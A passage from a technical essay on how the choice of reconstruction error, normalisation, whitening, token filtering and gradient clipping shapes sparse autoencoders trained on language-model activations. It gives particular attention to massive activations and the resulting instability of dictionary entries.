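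This could make rare features much easier to find. Suppose a feature is present on 1,000 of a billion tokens, and someone keeps the 0.1% of tokens with the worst reconstructions. If all 1,000 are in that set, the feature's frequency rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. A second SAE trained on the saved error vectors would then have a better chance of learning it.

The saved set would capture only features large enough to stand out from the background error. With a background error of 15, a missing feature of size 5 raises the total only to 15.8, well within the ordinary variation between tokens. The first SAE must also reconstruct the feature's tokens poorly. If it reconstructed them well using a mixture of unrelated entries, the errors would be small and the tokens would not be saved.

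The set is harder to sort than to collect, because garbled documents and other unusual text may also have large errors and so be mixed in with any missing features. One useful test is whether the error vectors share a direction. If two tokens share a feature of size 50 that the dictionary lacks, and their background errors are unrelated and of size 10, their error vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.96. The similarity would be near zero if the errors were entirely unrelated.

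A shared direction is good evidence of structure, but massive activations also share a direction. To decide whether a direction is worth a dictionary entry, someone would have to read the texts in which it occurs and check how removing the direction changes the model's output. The robust loss can shorten the list of tokens to examine, but it can't determine what counts as contamination.

### Robust errors in SAEs

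Apart from the unsquared error in early versions of *dictionary_learning*, no published SAE for language models appears to use a robust reconstruction error, whether Huber's, a coordinate-wise absolute error or a loss that levels off. Most work on SAE objectives has explored other changes. The designs that Shi and colleagues survey change how the SAE enforces sparsity, require good reconstruction at several dictionary sizes or optimise the effect on the model's behaviour. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, lists several variants of the loss function but describes none of them as robust. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) mentions objectives that replace the reconstruction error with the change in the model's output.

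"Robust" also has another meaning in this literature. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) alters some input tokens during training so that the learned entries work better on unfamiliar data, but it keeps the squared error.

The closest practice to discarding outliers is filtering activations by length. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that the team behind Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, removed extremely long activations before training but did not give the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. Each removed about 0.8% of activations at the early and middle layers they tested, so nearly all the removed activations were more than 20 times the median length. Unlike a robust loss, such a filter removes long activations that an SAE could reconstruct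 well and keeps activations of ordinary length however badly the SAE reconstructs them.

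## Squared error when a few activations are enormous

The very long activation vectors that the Qwen Scope team filtered out also occur in most other language models. They are long because of massive activations, which are huge values in a few coordinates on a few tokens. An SAE that fails to reconstruct these vectors can make an error over a hundred times the usual size, so they are an obvious case for checking whether squaring the error does harm.

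### Where massive activations come from

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The massive values appeared in only two coordinates, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. In Llama 2 13B, they appeared only on the first token, whatever that token was.

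These values barely change from one text to another. Setting four of them to zero in Llama 2 7B wrecked its predictions and cut its average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages instead made almost no difference. So the model depends on these values, but they carry very little information about the text.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these enormous activations arise. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which most SAEs reconstruct. One or two early blocks, usually feed-forward ones, add the huge values. The middle blocks leave them in place, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

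The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every text. This map turns the token's activation towards a direction that the feed-forward block amplifies. In each of seven models, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Researchers disagree about how the amplification works. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a simplification in the account above holds in only one of six models. They argue that a single coordinate of the feed-forward block's input triggers the amplification.

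Massive activations usually occur on attention sinks, which are tokens that receive attention when no token is worth attending to. In each attention head, the weights that a token gives to itself and earlier tokens must sum to one. As McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) explain in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, the spare weight collects on a token with little content. Before each attention block, the model rescales each token's activation vector to a standard length. On a sink token, this shrinks everything except the massive values almost to nothing. The result is nearly the same vector every time, which makes the token easy to single out, so a head can learn to direct its spare attention there.

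Attention sinks can exist without massive activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7B model with an extra normalisation step after each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while their measure of sinks fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. Giving each attention head a gate that depends on the current activation nearly eliminated both. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a smaller pilot in which a gate halved the largest activations without a matching drop in attention to the sink. Massive activations may therefore be less of a problem for SAEs trained on future models.

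The size of a massive activation also depends on training settings that have little to do with its function. One such setting is weight decay, a standard technique that pulls weights towards zero. Without it, the largest value in the 7B model rose from 3,818 to 12,275, and the model predicted text slightly worse. McClendon and colleagues found that the peak size is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the weight-decay coefficient. Halving the coefficient would therefore about double the massive values' contribution to squared error. The rescaling before each block removes most of this difference from the model's own computation.

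### One direction with most of the variance

If a share p of tokens lies at a distance A from the rest along one direction, the variance along that direction is p(1 − p)A². In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan classed 1.4% of tokens as having unusually long activation vectors, and *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) describes massive activations of around 3,000. With these figures, the variance is about 124,000. All other directions combined have a variance of about 4,100, so this direction, which is PC1, the direction along which activations vary most, should account for about 97% of the total.

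Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share in the middle layers of ten language models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and found values from about 70% to 99.9%. They then trained TopK SAEs with squared error on five million tokens per model, using k = 64 and four times as many dictionary entries as the activation has coordinates. For most models, they trained five SAEs with different random seeds.

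The usual score for an SAE is the share of variance it explains. Let w be PC1's share of the variance, U the fraction of all variance left unexplained, U₁ the fraction left unexplained along PC1, and U₂ the fraction left unexplained in the other directions. Squared lengths add across perpendicular directions, so

U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 so well that it accounted for less than 0.3% of the remaining error. Setting U₁ to zero gives

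U₂/U ≈ 1/(1 − w)

This ratio is the dominance factor. The formula matched the measured ratios to within 0.2% in all nine models tested, six of which appear here:

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained, all directions | Unexplained outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
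| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAEs rank first of the nine sets on the usual score, variance explained, at 99.96%, but they rank last when the first principal component (PC1) is excluded.

The effect is larger with shorter texts, because first tokens make up more of the data. On activations from Pythia-160M, PC1's share was 88% with 128-token texts but 33% with 2,049-token ones, and the ratio for a released SAE fell from 8.1 to 1.5. The main experiments used texts of at most 128 tokens, so they show the problem near its worst. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text lowers PC1's share to below 4%. In Qwen-2.5-7B it stays at 99.7%, because later tokens have massive activations too.

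### Important entries that do not recur

Paulo and Belrose found that most dictionary entries do not reappear when someone trains the same SAE again. Delisle and Tan tested whether the entries a model depends on most do reappear. They measured the model's dependence on an entry by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, setting that entry's coefficient to zero, and recording how much worse the model predicted text. They called an entry shared if its cosine similarity with some entry in another run was at least 0.7.

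In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 most important entries did not recur in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen-2.5-7B gave similar results. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 is least dominant, the top 50 recurred more often than other entries. The pattern also disappeared at the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds only 11% of the variance and 96% of the top 50 recurred.

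Delisle and Tan call a dictionary entry a tile if it is partly aligned with the first principal component (PC1), with a squared cosine similarity of at least 0.01 but well short of 1. They found 38 to 106 tiles per model, about 1% of the entries in use. In GPT-2, about 94% of the top 50 entries are tiles. At most 2.6% of tiles recurred, but entries with almost no alignment recurred at the normal rate. An entry with a squared similarity above 0.6 recurred in every run, though half of the dictionaries had no such entry.

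### Many ways to rebuild one direction

Tiles can differ from run to run because a single direction has many exact reconstructions. Delisle and Tan prove this with pairs of entries. Let v be PC1 and u any direction at right angles to it, both of length one, and take two entries

d₁ = v cos θ + u sin θ and d₂ = v cos θ − u sin θ

If both have the coefficient a/(2 cos θ), their u parts cancel and the sum is exactly av. This works for any θ below 90° and any u.

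For a = 3,000 and θ = 80°, each entry has a squared cosine similarity of 0.03 with PC1, which is typical of a tile, and each coefficient is about 8,640. A second run could replace u with a direction perpendicular to it. Its entries would have a cosine similarity of only 0.03 with those of the first run, yet both runs would reconstruct PC1 perfectly.

The same cancellation makes tiles look important. Removing one of the two entries leaves an error of length 8,640, but removing both leaves an error of only 3,000. In GPT-2, removing only the part of each top-50 entry's contribution that lies outside PC1 did 97.5% as much damage as removing the whole contribution.

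The importance ranking therefore depends on the test used. Delisle and Tan also tried replacing each coefficient with values that the same entry takes on other tokens where it is active. By that test, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 entries recurred in the same SAEs, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did. In a separate set of ten GPT-2 runs, leaving the first token of each text out of the ranking raised recurrence from 5.5% to 70%. Much of the instability in GPT-2 therefore comes from how the test treats that first token.

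Two entries are enough for an exact reconstruction, but trained SAEs use far more. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active entries were at least slightly aligned with PC1 in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In GPT-2, lowering k to 32 cut the typical number of tiles from 65 to 35, while doubling the dictionary size barely changed it, to 64. This is probably because TopK doesn't penalize active entries up to the limit, so using fewer wouldn't lower the training loss.

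An L1 penalty removes the tie because the two coefficients above add up to a/cos θ, or about 17,300 at 80°, while a single entry that points along PC1 has a coefficient of only 3,000. Delisle and Tan kept the squared error and added an L1 penalty to the TopK objective for GPT-2. At their highest setting, recurrence among the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active entries and the error outside PC1 each changed by less than 1%.

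With the penalty, the number of partly aligned entries rose from about 65 per run to 1,307, whereas the two-entry example suggests that a single aligned entry would replace them. The share of these entries that recurred across runs also rose, from 3% to 72%. The agreement between runs extended beyond PC1, since the average cosine similarity of matched top-50 entries still rose from 0.17 to 0.83 with PC1 projected out.

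The result is also fragile. In the separate set of ten GPT-2 runs, the same penalty left only 53 entries in use, and the SAEs explained none of the variance outside PC1. Those runs clipped large gradients, which may have contributed. Ordinary ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty did better, with top-50 recurrence of 95–100% in all eight models tested. BatchTopK and a version of JumpReLU with scheduled thresholds had the same problem as TopK.

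All these designs used squared error, so the differences in recurrence must come from how they enforce sparsity. But high recurrence is not proof of better features, because an L1 penalty favours the same directions in every run.

### Training without PC1

Delisle and Tan's main repair, bypass, is to subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the exact component back to the reconstruction. The model's predictions depend on that component; replacing it with its average raised Qwen-2.5-7B's prediction loss from 2.6 to 8.4.

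A simpler fix leaves the SAE unchanged and excludes every entry whose squared cosine similarity to PC1 is at least 0.01 from the importance ranking. This removes at most 4% of the entries in use. The table gives the percentage of entries that recurred under each approach.

| Model | All entries | Top 50 | Top 50, aligned entries excluded | Top 50, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
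| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

The two repairs do about equally well, so most of the gain in recurrence comes from ranking different entries rather than from learning a better dictionary. Across the whole dictionary, bypass changed recurrence by only a few percentage points, except in Qwen-2.5-7B, where recurrence rose from 48% to 61%.

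Bypass lowered the reconstruction error outside PC1 by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8–4.9% in the other eight models measured. It also reduced the harm from replacing the model's activations with reconstructions, by 44% in Qwen and by about 10% or less elsewhere. Bypass stores one extra number per token, but when k was lowered to 63 to compensate, at least two thirds of the gain remained in the four models tested.

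Qwen probably gains so much because PC1 takes up capacity on its ordinary tokens too. On those tokens, an average of 27 of Qwen's 64 active entries were at least slightly aligned with PC1, compared with 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B. In GPT-2 and Pythia, PC1 takes up capacity mainly on the 1–3% of tokens whose activation vectors are unusually long.

Other tests gave weaker or mixed results:

- **Classification.** Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers on 20 SAE entries for four text-labelling tasks. Bypass changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model.
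- **Interpretability.** For the top 100 entries, descriptions written by a language model became better at predicting when an entry is active in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the three Pythia models tested. They became worse in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.
- **Steering.** The task was to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top 50 entries. With the standard ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With bypass, it worked in 7%, 38% and 2% of cases, and excluding aligned entries from the ranking did about as well. Pythia-160M stayed at zero, and Gemma-2-2B stayed at about 65% throughout.

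Setting one entry along PC1 at the start of training was less successful. In GPT-2, it reduced the typical number of tiles from 65 to one and raised top-50 recurrence to 68%. But removing the tiles does not by itself free capacity for other features. The error outside PC1 rose by about 11%, possibly because the number of entries in use fell from about 2,860 to 2,110.

### Released dictionaries and vision models

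Many publicly released SAEs largely avoid the misleading score. Delisle and Tan divided the fraction of variance each SAE leaves unexplained outside PC1 by the fraction it leaves unexplained overall. The typical ratio was 1.02–1.05 for Llama Scope, OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs and Gemma Scope, Google's SAEs for Gemma 2, but 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. One Gemma Scope 2 SAE, for a middle layer of Gemma 3 1B, leaves 12% of all variance unexplained but 27% of the variance outside PC1.

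Preprocessing accounts for some of these low ratios. OpenAI's SAEs rescale every activation to a standard length. For one of them, the ratio is 1.03 on the rescaled activations but 10.9 on the originals. The evaluation of Llama Scope and both Gemma releases also left out special tokens such as the start-of-text marker, where massive activations are common.

Qwen Scope has a typical ratio of 99 when the test includes all tokens, but the cause is different. Qwen Scope removed activations with very large norms before training, so its SAEs reconstruct them badly. At one early layer, the total error was larger than if the SAE had always output the average activation. When the test excludes these activations, the ratio is about 1.03. Running such an SAE on all tokens requires the same filter.

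Massive activations also occur in vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. In DINOv2-base, PC1 holds 96% of the variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34% of the variance outside PC1. Bypass lowered the 34% by only one percentage point, and recurrence across the whole dictionary fell from 29% to 17%. Adding registers to the vision model worked better for unexplained variance, bringing the two percentages close together. Registers are extra tokens that give the model somewhere else to store massive activations, and they reduced PC1's share of the variance to about 4%. These tests used only 512 training images.

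Outside Qwen, bypass helped crosscoders most. These crosscoders reconstructed two sets of Pythia-1.4B activations at once. Bypass raised their top-50 recurrence from 3–4% to 83–93% and reduced their error outside PC1 by 21–31%, compared with 1.6% for an ordinary SAE on the same model.

### What a different error would change

Delisle and Tan did not vary the reconstruction error, so we can only infer the effect of leaving it unsquared. It probably would not fix the tiles for TopK. All exact reconstructions of PC1 have zero error, so any given ρ assigns them the same loss. Switching from squared to unsquared error therefore would not add a preference for one aligned entry over 64 partly aligned ones.

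An SAE trained with unsquared error would probably still learn PC1 first. In GPT-2, missing PC1 would add about 42 to the average unsquared error (1.4% of 3,000), compared with about 24 for everything else the SAE misses. With squared error, the figures are about 124,000 and 570. Switching to unsquared error would therefore reduce PC1's contribution from about 200 times the remaining error to less than twice it.

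After the SAE has learned PC1, long tokens may no longer have unusually large errors. The table gives the root-mean-square error outside PC1, calculated from Delisle and Tan's figures.

| Model | Tokens with massive activations | Ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 16 | 24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 13 | 20 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 145 | 34 |

Unsquared error gives every token the same pull, so switching to it late in training would raise the relative weight of GPT-2's massive tokens to about 1.5 times its previous value. In Qwen, the switch would cut their relative weight to about a quarter, so Qwen is where unsquared error is most likely to help, if it helps at all. Even in Qwen, the pull on a dictionary entry is also multiplied by the entry's coefficient, which can be in the thousands on these tokens with either error.

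Two of Delisle and Tan's experiments come close to changing the training error. In one, they removed the longest activations from training, which gives those tokens no weight. On the remaining tokens, the error outside PC1 fell by 0.4–1.5% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, and rose by 23% in Qwen. Massive tokens therefore do little harm to the reconstruction of ordinary tokens in the first three models. In Qwen, bypass reduced the error on the same ordinary tokens by 15%, which suggests that the problem there is the PC1 direction itself rather than the weight of a few tokens.

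The other experiment used whitening, which rescales directions towards equal variance before training, so errors along PC1 count for less. In Qwen, whitening cut the error outside PC1 by 39%, slightly more than bypass did in the same test, but made the total error 2.4 times as large. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, it changed the error outside PC1 by less than 2%. This is only indirect evidence about dropping the square, because whitening reweights directions, while unsquared error reweights tokens.

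A robust error that levels off could do more damage. An SAE trained with it from the start might never learn PC1, for the same reason that it might never learn the rare, large feature B. This could make GPT-2's predictions worse when its activations are replaced with the SAE's reconstructions. In the filtering experiment, the prediction loss after this replacement was 4.11 for the standard SAE and 5.32 for the SAE trained without long activations.

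Unsquared error would help more as a score. By a rough calculation for GPT-2, the standard SAE leaves about 20% of the average unsquared distance from the mean unexplained, or 37% if PC1 is left out of both the error and the distance. Leaving out PC1 therefore changes the unsquared score by less than a factor of 2, compared with a factor of 32 for the squared score. Reporting the squared score outside PC1 removes PC1's effect entirely and needs no retraining.

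## Normalisation, whitening and filtering as changes of objective

SAE teams add several steps to training, including filtering and whitening, while keeping squared error as the loss function in the code. Many of these steps change how much a token or a direction counts towards the loss, so two teams that both report squared error may be minimising different quantities. The table gives the error that training minimises after each step, in the units of the original activations. Here ‖x‖ is the length of an activation, e_k is the error along the k-th principal component, and σ_k² is the variance along that component.

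| Step | Error minimised | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Divide all activations by one constant κ | r²/κ² | Balance with the sparsity penalty |
| Rescale each activation to length 1 | r²/‖x‖² | Weight of each token |
| Whiten, then measure the error | e₁²/σ₁² + e₂²/σ₂² + … | Weight of each direction |
| Drop some tokens | r² on the tokens kept, 0 on the rest | Dropped tokens have no weight |
| Clip each token's gradient | r² up to a cutoff, then linear | Weight of badly reconstructed tokens |

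### One constant for the whole dataset

Anthropic divides all activations in the dataset by a single number so that their average length is √n, where n is the number of coordinates. This is meant to give the penalty coefficient λ the same meaning in models of different sizes. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gemma Scope* that the lengths of raw activations can differ between layers by several orders of magnitude. They divide the activations by a constant that makes the average squared length 1.

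Dividing the activations by a constant κ leaves the tokens' relative weights unchanged, but an L1 penalty of λ becomes an effective penalty of κλ, by the scale argument given for unsquared error. If the penalty counts active entries, as in Gemma Scope, the effective penalty is κ²λ.

Massive activations affect the two ways of choosing κ differently. In GPT-2, about 1.4% of activations have a length of around 3,000, while the rest have a length of about 64. The massive ones raise the average length from 64 to about 105, but the root-mean-square length to about 360. If the penalty is on the number of active entries, using the root-mean-square length would make it about 30 times stricter on ordinary tokens than it would be without the massive activations. Gemma Scope largely avoids this because it leaves out the start-of-text marker, where Gemma's massive activations mostly occur.

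### Rescaling each token

Gao and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1 before encoding it and computing the error. A token's squared error is then r²/‖x‖², where x is the original activation and r is the length of the error on the original scale. If two tokens have the same r but one's activation is 50 times longer, that token's squared error counts 1/2,500 as much. If r is instead a tenth of the activation's length for both tokens, they count equally.

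Scaling each activation to unit length changes which features get a dictionary entry. For example, suppose a common small feature A is present on 10% of tokens with coefficient 1, and a rare large feature B is present on 0.01% of tokens with coefficient 50. If the other features on each token have a combined length of 28, an entry for a feature with coefficient a lowers the loss by a²/(a² + 28²) on each token where the feature is present. Averaged over all tokens, the reduction is 0.00013 for A and 0.00008 for B. Under plain squared error, the reduction is 2.5 times larger for B than for A.

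After rescaling, the gain per token can never exceed 1, so a larger coefficient eventually stops helping, as it does under a robust error that levels off. But a token's weight under rescaling depends on the length of its activation, not on the size of its error, so the weight does not vanish while B is missing. A token that consists almost entirely of a missing feature has an error of nearly 1, the largest that ordinarily occurs. In the earlier example of a missing feature that slightly overlaps an existing entry, the pull on that entry was 0.39a² under squared error, and after rescaling it is 0.39 for any a.

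Statisticians use the same technique in spherical PCA, which scales every centred data point to length 1 and then runs ordinary PCA. In the two-dimensional example used earlier, an extra point of length 1,000 rotated the best-fitting line by 44°. With spherical PCA, the extra point rotates the line by about 0.009°, whatever the point's length. For data with an elliptical distribution, such as the normal, spherical PCA finds the same principal directions as ordinary PCA. Activations built from sparse features are not elliptical, so this guarantee does not apply to SAEs.

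Gao and colleagues also centre activations differently from spherical PCA, subtracting the average of each token's own coordinates rather than a centre computed from the whole dataset. This removes the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so an SAE trained this way cannot learn anything along it. This loses little in GPT-2, because each block begins by subtracting the same average and rescaling the result. That rescaling is also the best argument for unit-length scaling, because it makes the rest of the model depend mostly on an activation's direction.

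Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with this kind of scaling and undid it before measuring the error. Compared with standard training, the scaling changed the error outside PC1 by about 1% or less in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, but raised it by 47% in Qwen-2.5-7B. A likely reason is that Qwen's very long tokens also have large errors outside PC1, which add almost nothing to the loss after rescaling. A feature with coefficient 10 contributes 0.00001 to the rescaled loss on a token of length 3,000, compared with 0.024 on a token of length 64.

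### What the length carries

An SAE trained on unit-length activations doesn't receive their original length, so no dictionary entry can represent it. Anyone who puts the reconstruction back into the model has to store the length separately. The coefficients also change meaning, because a feature that contributes equally to two activations gets half the coefficient in the one that is twice as long.

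Delisle and Tan found that, across eight models, the length alone explained 17–26% of the variation in a token's position in the text and 2–32% of the variation in its surprisal, or how unexpected it is. The length explained almost none of the variation in how common a token is. The coefficient along PC1 predicted all three about as well as the length did, so much of the length's predictive power probably comes from whether the token has a massive activation. This suggests that rescaling loses little about the content of ordinary tokens. Rescaling would still remove any feature that the model expresses through overall length, and these tests did not look for such features.

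### Whitening the error

Whitening rotates activations onto their principal components and divides each component k by its standard deviation σ_k, so that every direction has variance 1. Computing the reconstruction error after whitening therefore weights the squared error along component k by 1/σ_k². In GPT-2, the variance along PC1 is about 124,000 and the average along the other 767 directions is about 5, so an error along PC1 counts roughly 1/23,000 as much as an error of the same size along a direction with average variance.

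After whitening, the gain from an entry for a feature along a principal component is the fraction of that component's variance caused by the feature. Suppose the other features add a variance of 0.05 along each of the directions of A, B and C, where C is as rare as B and as small as A. The gains are then 0.64 for A, 0.83 for B and 0.002 for C. Whitening nearly removes the difference between A and B, but it helps C only if almost nothing else varies along C's direction. It also gives every direction the same total variance, including directions that contain only noise.

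Whitening usually includes a small constant that limits how much it scales up directions with almost no variance. Delisle and Tan add one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance to the variance of every direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where PC1 holds 99.9% of the variance, that constant is about 300 times the average variance of the other directions. Whitening this model's activations therefore mainly shrinks PC1, while most other directions keep their relative weights. This may explain why whitening reduced Qwen's error outside PC1 by almost the same amount as bypass, which removes PC1 before training.

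### Whitening the input only

A different version of whitening leaves the error alone. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, whiten the activations before encoding but undo the whitening before they compute the squared error. They trained ReLU and TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 entries on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and another of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens for each SAE. They then scored each SAE on five measures from SAEBench:

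- **Prediction** is how well the language model predicts text when it uses the SAE's reconstructions.
- **Explained variance** is the usual reconstruction score.
- **Probing** is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single dictionary entry, averaged over 35 yes-or-no tasks.
- **Spurious correlation removal** is how well removing 20 entries stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession.
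- **Targeted perturbation** is how far removing 20 entries linked to one class harms the detection of that class alone.

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
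| Targeted perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening improved probing by about 5 percentage points in both designs but worsened both reconstruction measures. The last two measures improved clearly only for ReLU, and the whitened ReLU SAEs still scored below the unwhitened TopK ones on both. Sarawatula and Klindt report a 372% gain in targeted perturbation for ReLU, but the score before whitening was very low.

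The sparsity penalty also complicates the ReLU comparison. It applies to coefficients in the whitened space, where one unit along component k corresponds to a length of σ_k in the original space. If entries have length one in the whitened space, the L1 penalty reduces the SAE's reconstruction along component k by λ/(2σ_k). With λ = 0.4, the reduction is 0.02 where σ_k is 10 and 0.2 where σ_k is 1, so whitening makes the penalty lighter in directions of higher variance. The paired ReLU SAEs use the same λ, so they may differ in how many entries are active, which could account for part of the gains.

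TopK has no sparsity penalty, so its result is more informative. Whitening and its inverse are both linear maps, so the encoder and decoder can absorb them. If dictionary entries can have any length, a whitened TopK SAE can compute the same functions as an ordinary one, with the same loss, and the best solution is the same. Implementations usually fix the length of the entries, and whitening then also affects which coefficients rank among the k largest. Most of the 5-point gain in probing must therefore come from where training starts, the path it takes and how the SAE ranks coefficients. Any experiment that compares two reconstruction errors would have to keep these factors fixed, because they can shift the scores even when the error is unchanged.

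Sarawatula and Klindt's own explanation is that whitening makes the loss easier to optimise. They support this by simulating two sparse sources mixed in two dimensions. The dictionaries that gave the sparsest coefficients were the ones closest to the true dictionary only after whitening. The simulation has no superposition, so it is weak evidence about language models.

### Dropping tokens

Leaving a token out of training sets its weight in the loss to zero, which is the most extreme way to make the loss robust to it. Lieberum and colleagues leave out padding and the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, without giving a reason. For SAEs trained on instruction-tuned Gemma 2, they also leave out the tokens that introduce the user's message, explaining that these have much larger activations and are the same in every document.

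The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) filters out extremely long activations "to stabilize the reconstruction objective". These activations were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token of a sequence.

The features an SAE can miss when a token is dropped from its training data depend on that token and the text before it, because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A start marker at the beginning of every text has the same activation every time, as do the fixed tokens that follow it, so dropping them loses no features that vary between texts. An end marker comes after the whole text, so its activation could summarise the text. If end markers are dropped, the SAE's dictionary will have no entry for a feature that occurs only there. In Qwen3, the first token is often an ordinary word, so its activation reflects that word but no context.

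A length filter is riskier when massive activations also occur later in a text, as they do in Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan's cutoffs mostly removed 0.8% of activations, or 8 million tokens in every billion. That is enough to include every occurrence of a feature present on 100,000 tokens. If the filter removes only some of a feature's tokens, the feature's gain falls in proportion, so a feature that loses nine tenths of its tokens keeps a tenth of its gain.

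A feature is unlikely to trigger such a filter by itself. If a typical activation has length 28 and the cutoff is ten times that, a feature would need a coefficient of about 280 to push a token past it. B, with a coefficient of 50, only doubles the activation's length. The features at risk are those that share a token with a massive activation, whatever their own size.

Filtering tokens by identity or position can also miss the ones it is meant to remove. In Gemma-2-2B, leaving out special tokens lowers PC1's share of the variance from 77% to 15%. But in Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token works only if each text begins with a start marker. When Delisle and Tan ran the model without one, leaving out the first token still left PC1 with 91% of the variance.

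The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained without long activations reconstructed those activations badly, as the Qwen Scope SAEs did. Over all tokens, the total squared error in GPT-2 was 3.5 times what it would have been if the SAE had always output the average activation, and in Gemma-2-2B it was 6.4 times. Someone who monitors a model with such an SAE and applies the same filter will learn nothing about the tokens the filter removes.

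Text length matters here too, because first tokens make up 1.6% of the data in the 64-token texts that Gao and colleagues use but would make up 0.1% in texts of 1,024 tokens.

### Clipping gradients

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a threshold τ to length τ. Suppose training clips the gradient of each token's squared error with respect to its reconstruction. For an error of length r, the gradient has length 2r until it reaches τ, and stays at τ for larger errors. This matches the gradient of the Huber loss with a cutoff of τ/2, apart from a constant factor.

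*Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for linear classifiers trained on one example at a time. Clipping the gradient is equivalent to using a loss that becomes linear beyond a threshold, and the threshold is lower for inputs with larger norms. The same argument applies to an SAE's decoder when the coefficients are fixed. A token's gradient then has norm 2r‖c‖, where c is its vector of coefficients, and the loss becomes linear once r exceeds τ/(2‖c‖). Clipping therefore limits the norm of each token's gradient to τ. Huber's error alone does not limit it, because the gradient still grows with the coefficients.

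SAE training usually clips the gradient of a whole batch, which is much less like changing the loss. Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 recipes both clip the batch gradient to length 1. This multiplies every token's contribution to the gradient by the same factor, so the tokens' relative weights within the batch stay the same. Menon and colleagues point out that no simple change of loss has the same effect, because the factor depends on which other examples are in the batch.

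Batch clipping resembles a robust error for outliers that are very large and very rare. Suppose a token occurs once in a million tokens and makes the gradient of its batch ten times the threshold. Clipping then cuts the contribution of every token in that batch by 90%, but with 4,096 tokens per batch this happens to only one batch in about 240. GPT-2's massive activations are far more common. An average batch of that size would contain 57 of them, so clipping would shrink every batch's gradient by a similar factor and leave the tokens' relative weights almost unchanged.

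Anthropic's later batches of 32,768 tokens weaken the resemblance further, because each token contributes an eighth as much to the average gradient as in a batch of 4,096. Anthropic also suggests that better initial values might make clipping unnecessary, so it seems to use clipping for stability rather than robustness.

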